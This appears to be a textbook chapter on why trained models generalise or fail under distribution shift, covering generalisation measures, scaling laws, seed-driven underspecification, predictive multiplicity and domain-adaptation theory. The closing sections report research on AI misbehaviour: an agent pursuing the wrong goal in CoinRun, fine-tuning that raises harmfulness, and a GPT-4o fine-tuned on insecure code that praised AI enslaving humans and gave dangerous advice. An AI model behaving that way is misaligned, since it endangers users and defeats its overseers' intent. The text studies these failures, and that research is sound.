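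If simplicity explains generalisation, some measure of simplicity should predict which trained networks generalise well. Attempts to find one have had mixed results. For linear models, gradient descent finds the fitting solution whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). But when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST digits, the norm of this solution rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks and reported surprising failures and promising candidates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from these in many settings. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation in at least one setting.

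*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Michael Gastpar and colleagues, whose title replies to Jiang's, shows that no measure can be accurate in every possible world. The oatmeal example illustrates why. If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common, the rule "no bowl is tasty" has a risk of 0 when neither of the untasted kinds is tasty and 1/4 when both are. A number calculated from the rule and the six tastings is the same in both cases, so it cannot be close to the risk in both. An upper bound that holds in both cases must be at least 1/4, which is too high when the risk is 0. The same limit applies to a network large enough to fit the training images and still give new images any combination of labels.

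In a related objection, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations like Wilson's must also assume that simple hypotheses tend to be right, because they appeal to the simplicity of an individual hypothesis. VC theory appeals instead to the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses. Compression bounds are theorems about individual hypotheses, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the bounds are tight only if hypotheses that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen prior.

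Wilson is right that existing theory can certify some large networks once compressed, but there is still no explanation for why functions that fit photographs or text have short descriptions in the codes people use. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible answers without endorsing any. The world may be simple, or people may collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns. The explanation may also differ between fields.

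### Forecasting the loss before training

Nobody can evaluate a compression bound before training, because it depends on how well the finished network fits the data and how far it compresses. A VC bound is available beforehand, but for large networks it is vacuous. People planning an expensive training run rely instead on *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to the losses of models that already exist. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the form

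L(N, T) = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

where L is the average loss, N the number of weights and T the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The researchers estimate all five constants from earlier runs.

Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N times T, so we can use the formula to find the best N and T for a fixed amount of computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that weights and tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight, and that many models of the time were trained on far too little data for their size. *EfficientLLM* (2025) describes their test of this conclusion. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and about 300 billion training tokens, roughly one token per weight. Hoffmann's team used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens,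 and it performed better than Gopher.

A scaling law can be much more accurate than a bound, but it carries no guarantee. It is a rule inferred from examples, and extending it to a larger model assumes the trend will continue. Finzi and colleagues note that the curve differs considerably between kinds of data, but only a little between network designs and training methods. A forecast for English text may therefore not apply to computer code.

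Scaling laws and both kinds of bound concern average loss, which may barely change when a model's behaviour changes in a particular case. Suppose that at one position in a million, a model's probability for the correct token drops from 90% to 0.01%. The average loss rises by about 0.000009 nats, too little to notice in a total of about 2 nats. But the correct token could be "poisonous", in an answer to someone asking whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

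## Models with equal test scores that behave differently

Suppose that in one wood every poisonous mushroom smells foul and has a ring on its stalk, and no edible mushroom has either feature. A rule that classifies by smell and a rule that classifies by the ring both have a risk of zero there, so no test set from that wood, however large, can distinguish them. In a second wood, some foul-smelling mushrooms have no ring. The two rules classify these mushrooms differently, and someone who relies on the wrong rule may be poisoned.

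*Underspecification* occurs when training and testing leave several hypotheses that score equally but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it using the set of hypotheses whose risk on the training distribution is close to the lowest. This set may include one that also works in the second wood, but a procedure that responds only to that risk does not favour it.

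Many settings of a neural network's weights give almost the same test score. The random starting weights and the order of the training examples depend on a *seed*, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Changing the seed can change which of these settings training reaches, and therefore which function the network computes.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a misleading feature improves the score. They mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. Since the ink helped predict the labels, retraining would probably reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retrained networks differ from one another, and some may not have the fault.

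### A hundred versions of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers adapt such a model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same dataset, MNLI. Each example in MNLI is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

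Every network's accuracy on 9,815 new pairs from MNLI was between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 networks labeled 6,526 pairs correctly, and all 100 labeled 526 pairs incorrectly.

In MNLI, when one sentence implies another, the two tend to share words. A network can therefore score well by answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that includes many on which the shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object in this way, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy was reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS but varied widely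 on the sixth, where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second.

McCoy and colleagues think training on MNLI has many end points that are about equally good, and that a learner with little bias of its own may reach any of them. The pretraining seed matters too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Accuracy on HANS had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on MNLI, so choosing the network with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped to find the one that did best on HANS.

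### Photographs of objects and retinas

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested each network on ordinary test images, on altered copies of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across networks (percentage points) |
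|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Mean accuracy falls because distribution shift affects all the networks. The last column shows the differences between them, which are more than 20 times as large for pixelated images as for ordinary ones, but only about twice as large for ObjectNet. The problem remained when a larger network was pretrained on about 300 million images. It reached 86.2% on ordinary images with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points when the contrast was changed.

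In the medical case, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting weights. Such networks could help clinics that have too few doctors, but these clinics may use different cameras. The researchers tested the ten networks on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between the networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test set of 3,712 images, and a statistical test that allowed for the smaller sample gave z = 2.47 (p = 0.007).

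For the new camera, a given score also corresponded to markedly different frequencies of disease in two of the networks, although the frequencies were nearly the same for each of the four familiar camera types. A clinic's risk estimates for its patients could therefore depend on an arbitrarily chosen seed. The experiment tested only ten networks and one new camera, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

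### Language models since 2025

Pretraining a large language model many times is expensive, so the newer evidence comes mainly from small models and from repeated fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. Agreement on individual answers was weaker, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If a test has four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

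Some of this disagreement may disappear in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged. Late in training the larger ones converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Convergence was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

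Fine-tuning can add further variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning each model on each dataset five times, with different seeds, and then testing it with requests it ought to refuse. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, by an amount that depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

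Changing only the random seed can also change a model's ordinary test scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores from repeated fine-tuning runs with different seeds varied by roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 percentage points on the 1,000-question benchmark. A gap of several points between two training methods may therefore come from the seeds if each method was run only once. Averaging over seeds can help. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that scores for cognitive biases varied moderately across three seeds, but that their averages correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned models.

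### One model, thirty answers

A language model can also contradict itself without any retraining, because it usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from such inconsistency. Several of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they presented the paper at the ICLR conference in April 2026. They put each question to the same model about 30 times or more and split the error into two parts:

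error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error (bias² plus variance) that is variance. In the coding tasks, a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If 27 of 30 attempts pass, the average is 0.9, bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so 90% of the error is variance. If all 30 attempts fail, the variance is 0, and so is the error-incoherence. A high share therefore means that the model fails inconsistently, which can be true even if it rarely fails.

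Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The share of variance was higher for questions that led to longer reasoning, which were also the harder ones. Difficulty does not explain the whole effect, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning also had a higher share of variance, although their accuracy was similar.

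Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but a system that acts in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

They conclude that advanced systems' failures at hard tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their method requires tasks with known right answers, and they believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that if an objective is wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

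Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion for governance, which Kinne interprets as advice to organisations to concentrate on preventing accidents instead of constraining wrong goals. Kinne objects that consistency on benchmark questions cannot reveal "epistemic drift", in which a model remains consistent and passes its validation tests while its outputs gradually move away from the truth. Organisations often validate a system only once, and Kinne argues that any later update or fine-tuning may shift it.

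Kinne gives no measurement of drift. The essay cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, but early recalls are not evidence that the devices changed after testing. Hägele and colleagues also draw a different lesson from the one Kinne attributes to them. They say their results make research on wrongly specified goals relatively more important. Still, the central objection is sound. An organisation cannot tell from results on questions with known answers how often a system will be consistently wrong where nobody has the answers.

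Each BERT network always gives the same label to the same pair of sentences, so testing it 30 times on that pair would reveal no variance. A network can score 0% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects without its MNLI score showing this. The variation appears only when someone compares the network with the other 99.

### How many decisions depend on the choice of model

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The *Rashomon set* contains every hypothesis in the class H whose error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest:

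{ h in H : Rₙ(h) ≤ lowest Rₙ in H + ε }

Some researchers measure this error on the training examples, others on held-out ones.

A problem has *predictive multiplicity* if models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of it. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set predicts differently from the model in use. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if one other model from the set replaced the model in use.

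They illustrate the measures with an example that also works with mushrooms. Suppose there are 25 mushrooms of each of the four kinds below, and the class contains only linear rules. Four rules tie for the lowest error.

| Ring | Spots | Truth | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Edible | Edible | Edible | Edible | Poisonous |
| No | Yes | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous |
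| Yes | No | Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | Yes | Edible | Poisonous | Edible | Edible | Edible |

Each rule mislabels 25 mushrooms. Switching from rule A to any of the others changes 50 labels, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every mushroom, at least one of the other rules gives a different label than rule A does, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy is at most twice the error of the model in use, plus ε. The four rules reach this limit, while the BERT networks stayed far below it. With errors of about 16%, two of the networks could have disagreed on about 32% of the MNLI pairs, but on average they disagreed on 6.9%. The limit guarantees little on data such as HANS, where the errors can be large.

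Marx and colleagues applied their measures to data on reoffending that the news organisation ProPublica had published. One linear model was 1% less accurate than the best but made a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model. A similar analysis in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that 35.3% of breast cancer risk estimates varied by at least 20% across near-optimal models.

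The figures for reoffending are worst cases, because Marx and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for the models that disagreed most. Models found without such a search may agree much more. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a system for assessing the risk of reoffending that has been in use for over 15 years. They found many models with similar accuracy but no severe conflict between their predictions. Where predictions do differ, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of these models assigns.

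The number of models in a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how many people are affected by the choice among them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets and varied each source of randomness separately. Compared with varying the order of the data, varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks with nearly equal scores but more disagreement among them.

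### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can also reach the same output in different ways. Nearly all the BERT networks recognised that "the tourists by the actor called the authors" implies "the tourists called the authors". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the networks that did relatively well on the misleading HANS sentences used syntax, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. The explanation that a network answered correctly because it identified the tourists as the subject of "called" could therefore be true of a network that uses syntax, but would be false of one that only compares words.

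Apicella and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing networks that gave the same label to the same input. They used four methods that score how much each feature contributed to an output, and found that networks with similar accuracy can rely on different features. On the tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally had the least overlap in their highest-scoring features. They caution that different scores do not prove that the networks work differently inside. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, also reports that models in a Rashomon set often have conflicting feature scores.

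Breiman was concerned with what people infer about the world from a model. If equally accurate models imply different accounts of how the data came about, a good score is no reason to believe one account over the others. The same problem affects explanations of individual decisions, as when a lender explains a refusal to an applicant, a case Marx and colleagues raise. Suppose the lender's model refused the loan because the applicant had only recently started a job. After retraining, an equally accurate model might refuse the same applicant because of existing debts. The lender's explanation would then be false of the new model, even though the decision and the test score were the same.

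## When new situations differ from the training data

The choice between equally accurate rules matters most when new cases differ from the training data. Suppose a program is trained to tell cows from camels, and almost all the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One rule classifies by the shape of the animal and another by the background. Each mislabels 5% of the photographs, so a test set from the same collection gives no reason to prefer either. But on a farm at the edge of a desert, where the cows stand on sand, the background rule will label nearly every cow a camel.

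### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

The distribution of labelled examples can change in two ways. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but each input keeps its correct label. For example, more of the photographs may show cows on sand, but their correct label is still "cow". The relation between inputs and labels can also change, so that the same input has a different correct label. Both changes can occur when a spam filter gets a new user, who may receive different messages than earlier users did and may want newsletters that those users marked as spam.

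Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a simple bound with a separate term for each change:

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + d₁ + (difference between the labelling rules)

R_old(h) is the risk of h under the training distribution, and R_new(h) is its risk under the new one. The last term is zero if only the inputs have changed. The term d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If no photograph occurs in both collections, d₁ is 2 and the bound is useless. Also, no one can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

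### A bound that depends on the hypothesis class

Many differences between two collections do not matter for the task. If a new camera makes every photograph slightly larger, d₁ takes its highest value, although rules about shape or background work as well as before. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only differences that affect how often two hypotheses in the class H disagree. Their main bound is

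R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here ½d is half of a *divergence* between the old and new inputs. It equals the largest value, over all pairs h and h′ in H, of

| P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′) |

and λ is the lowest value, over all h in H, of R_old(h) + R_new(h). A small λ means that at least one hypothesis does well in both situations.

Suppose H contains only the shape rule and the background rule, which make their mistakes independently. Somebody then swaps the backgrounds, so that most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass.

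| | Old photographs | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Background rule is wrong | 5% | 95% |
| The two rules disagree | 9.5% | 90.5% |

With only two labels, the rules disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. For the old photographs, the probability of this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. For the new ones it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The difference gives ½d = 0.81. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, so λ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The bound is therefore

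0.05 + 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.96

for both rules. It is almost exact for the background rule and far too high for the shape rule. Only R_old(h) depends on the rule, and both rules have the same old error. Any valid bound based on these three quantities would have to be at least 0.95 for the shape rule too.

The same numbers illustrate the proof. If the background rule mislabels a new photograph, either the shape rule also mislabels it or the two rules disagree. The background rule's error on new photographs is therefore at most the shape rule's 5% error plus the 90.5% rate of disagreement. That rate is 81 points higher than the 9.5% rate on old photographs. The rules can disagree about an old photograph only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 5% of old photographs.

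A team can estimate the divergence without any new labels by training a classifier to distinguish old photographs from new ones. In the example, the best classifier labels a photograph "new" whenever the two rules disagree. It misclassifies about 9.5% of the photographs from each collection, and subtracting both error rates from 1 gives 0.81 again. Sampling error adds a term to the bound, which for this class and 99% confidence is about 0.20 with 10,000 unlabelled photographs from each collection and about 0.02 with a million. For most larger classes, finding the best classifier is computationally intractable, so people have to approximate it.

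### Why λ cannot be measured without new labels

A test set gives an estimate of R_old(h), and unlabelled photographs give an estimate of the divergence. Estimating λ requires labels from the new situation, because λ depends on errors there. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses a construction to show why unlabelled data cannot replace these labels. The same construction can be made with mushrooms.

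Suppose the caps in the old wood are 1, 3, 5, …, 99 millimetres wide, all widths are equally common, and every mushroom is edible. In the new wood the widths are 2, 4, 6, …, 100. The class contains the rules that label a mushroom poisonous if its cap is wider than a limit t. Two such rules disagree only about caps between their limits. Any range of widths contains nearly equal shares of the old and new mushrooms, so half the divergence is 0.02. The table gives the bound for the rule "every mushroom is edible" in two possible new woods.

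| Truth about the new wood | λ | Bound on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mushroom is edible | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Every mushroom is poisonous | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |

A learner with labelled mushrooms from the old wood and unlabelled ones from the new wood has the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine λ. Whatever label it gives a new mushroom is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its errors in the two cases therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

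The general theorem covers every learning algorithm and all sample sizes. For any class with a finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs, there are distributions and a labelling for which the new error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This can happen however small the divergence is, and even under covariate shift. Covariate shift holds in the mushroom example because no width occurs in both woods, so no width changes its label.

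A companion theorem shows that a small λ is not enough either if the divergence is large. In the cows and camels example, suppose the correct labels for the new photographs could follow either the shape or the background. In both cases λ is 0.10, because one of the two rules works on both the old and the new photographs, but the old labels and the new photographs do not determine which. People know that a cow on sand is still a cow, but a learner has this knowledge only if someone provides it through labels or the choice of hypothesis class.

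A small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient, even for an algorithm that only minimises its training error. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

One common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. The impossibility paper shows that this can help greatly or do great harm. Suppose caps in the old wood are spread evenly between 0 and 100 millimetres. Mushrooms up to 70 millimetres are edible, those between 70 and 90 are poisonous, and wider ones are edible again. The available rules label a mushroom edible if its cap is narrower than t. Ordinary training picks t = 70, which is wrong only about the widest tenth. The new wood contains only caps wider than 90 millimetres, so reweighting picks t = 100. The learner has the same data whether the mushrooms in the new wood are edible or poisonous, but reweighting reduces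 the error there from 100% to nearly zero if they are edible, as in the old wood, and raises it from zero to nearly 100% if they are poisonous.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, make the stronger assumptions that the two distributions are closely related and that a small class of rules contains a perfect one for the new task. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new situation, which are often much cheaper to obtain.

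These results apply only when the learner has no labels from the new situation. In the example of odd and even widths, one labelled mushroom from the new wood would have been enough to settle the question.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner can have a guarantee for any change in the inputs if it may decline to answer on some of them. They assume that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the hypothesis class. This makes λ zero, so the guarantee does not cover the wood where every even-width cap is poisonous.

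The Rejectron algorithm needs labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. It begins with a hypothesis h that fits the old examples. It then looks for another hypothesis in the class that also fits them but disagrees with h on many of the new inputs the algorithm still accepts, where "many" means more than a small share ε of all the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again. It stops when there is no such hypothesis.

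If h is the smell rule from the earlier example of two woods, and many mushrooms in the second wood smell foul but have no ring, Rejectron will find the ring rule and abstain on those mushrooms.

Few errors remain when the search ends, because the true rule fits all the training examples and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of all the new inputs, the search would have continued. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, because every hypothesis it uses agrees with h on all of them. If the VC dimension is small compared with the sample, Rejectron will therefore rarely abstain on further inputs from the old distribution.

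With n labelled old examples and n unlabelled new ones, a class of VC dimension d and confidence 1 − δ, the program wrongly labels at most 2ε* of new inputs and abstains on at most ε* of old ones, where

ε* = √( 8d · ln(2n) / n ) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For conjunctions over 20 features, 99% confidence and ε* = 0.1, this requires about 208,000 examples of each kind. When the distribution stays the same, the formula for finite classes requires only 266 labelled examples for an error of 10%. Part of the difference comes from cruder constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, where every algorithm needs a number of labelled examples proportional to d/ε² instead of d/ε.

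The guarantee does not limit how often the program abstains on new inputs. If the new distribution does not overlap with the old one, the program may abstain on all of them. The error limit is a share of all new inputs, including those on which the program abstains, so a program that answers for only 2% of new inputs could meet a 2% limit even if every answer were wrong.

The result is weaker still when no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose we know only that some rule in the class has an error of at most η in both situations. Then no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate on new inputs and its abstention rate on old inputs both stay below √(η/8). In the cows and camels example, η is 5%, so this limit is about 8%.

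The unlabelled new inputs are essential because an opponent who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of one test set was nearly identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, an existing network that decides when to abstain without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this set, but only 0.8% on a set where capital letters replaced those copies. On both sets, a simple version of the new method, which trains a classifier to recognise inputs that look new, could keep errors and unnecessary abstentions low.

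Abstaining can still be unfair or dangerous. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when a training set underrepresents some people, as in commercial systems that misclassified the gender of people with dark skin. A program that abstains more often for such people may harm them too, and the right solution may be to collect better data.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

A program can accept or reject the new situation as a whole instead of judging each input. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires two guarantees, each with high probability. If the program accepts, its hypothesis must have an error of at most ε on the new inputs. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the program must accept. It may reject a harmless shift, since the second guarantee covers only identical distributions.

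One of their methods compares averages. Let the shape feature be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and the background feature +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If half the animals are cows, both features average zero before and after the swap, so checking each feature separately doesn't detect the change. But the average of their product is 0.81 for the old photographs and −0.81 for the new ones. A test that includes products of two features would reject the new photographs, even if the program had learned the shape rule and would have done well on them.

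The general method compares the averages of all products of up to k features. If they match closely enough, the program fits a polynomial of degree k to the old labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction. This works for classes whose rules lie between two such polynomials that are close together on average. The running time grows roughly as the number of features raised to the power k, so the method is fast only when a small k is enough.

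Klivans and colleagues use another method for a rule that divides inputs by a line through the origin. The old examples determine the line's angle closely but not exactly, which leaves a narrow wedge of inputs whose labels are uncertain. The program accepts the new inputs if few of them fall in the wedge.

Both methods assume that the old distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve in many dimensions or yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. Photographs satisfy neither assumption. Even under such assumptions, efficient testing is not always possible. For *monotone* rules over d features, where changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn a positive answer negative, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d, while testing for harmful shift needs time that grows like 2 to a power proportional to d. If no rule fits both situations perfectly,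 the guarantee allows an error proportional to λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some such dependence is unavoidable, so accepting a new situation still requires an assumption about its labels.

Without assumptions about the distribution of old or new inputs, rejecting whole situations is as hard as abstaining on individual inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove this by turning a program that tests whole situations into one that abstains on single inputs. If the first program accepts, the second can answer for every input. If the first rejects, it has detected a difference between old and new inputs, which helps to divide the inputs into regions. The first program accepts in some of these regions, and the rest contain almost only old inputs or almost only new ones. The second program abstains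 where almost all the inputs are new.

Find-S can learn a conjunction in one pass, but abstaining reliably with conjunctions is computationally at least as hard as learning DNF rules, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. By the equivalence, testing for shift is equally hard, and the same difficulty applies to linear rules. The result assumes that the learner only receives examples. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that if the learner can also choose inputs and ask for their labels before seeing the new situation, it can learn linear rules and abstain efficiently, whatever the two distributions are.

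### How well old scores predict new ones

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, examined what usually happens to image classifiers. It compared many models' accuracy on images similar to their training data with their accuracy on images that differed from it. After rescaling, the two accuracies had a nearly linear relation for many shifts, including new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Accuracy usually fell on the different images, but models that did better on the similar images also tended to do better on the different ones. The relation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for microscope images of tissue.

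Such a line is a pattern across models and datasets, and it is not guaranteed to hold for the next shift. It can also hide groups of inputs for which the ranking of models reverses. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports on work at MIT by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others, who found that the model with the best average score could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the data in a new setting.

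Biologists disagree about how well their models transfer to new conditions. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that most or all current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. They cite a network that learned to identify animals from more than 3 million camera-trap photographs from 18 American studies. In a 2020 evaluation, its accuracy fell from about 97% on familiar data to as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. They also cite work on bird flocks in which the models with the best standard scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand.

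These examples show that a high test score can be a poor guide to performance in new situations, but the article reports no new experiment and does not establish how often this happens. The 36% is the lowest figure among the new datasets, not a typical one. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review of AI for camera traps, describes the evidence as conflicting. Some studies report large drops in performance at new locations, while others find that classifiers trained on varied data from many sites still perform acceptably there.

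The choice of measure can also hide a loss of accuracy. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* tested predictions of how cancer cells respond to drugs. When the cells came from a tissue absent from the training data, ordinary scores fell only slightly, because they mostly reflected differences between the drugs. After the researchers corrected for this, the correlation between predicted and actual responses for one standard method fell from 0.43 to 0.29.

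O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend online tools that let users try a model on their own labelled data, because they think the only true evaluation for a particular use relies on data from that use. The impossibility theorems support this advice, because labels from the new situation are what a learner lacks when it cannot determine λ. Gillenwater and Greene (2026), in *Generalization of biological foundation models requires prospective validation across contexts*, also want model builders to publish their predictions before seeing the experimental results, to guard against adjusting a model to known answers.

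### Going right instead of finding the coin

A system can also remain skilful in a new situation while pursuing the wrong result. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

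The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin. An agent that had forgotten how to play would have failed early and obviously, but this one played well, so only someone who knew that the aim was the coin could recognise the failure.

As with the cows and camels, one rule would have succeeded in both situations, but training did not ensure that the agent learned it. The remedy was also similar to adding labels from the new situation. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. This worked because they already knew which two goals the original levels did not distinguish.

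### Insecure code and answers about other subjects

The new situation may have no obvious connection with the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

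On eight questions that the researchers had selected to show the effect clearly, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Because of that selection, 20% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6%.

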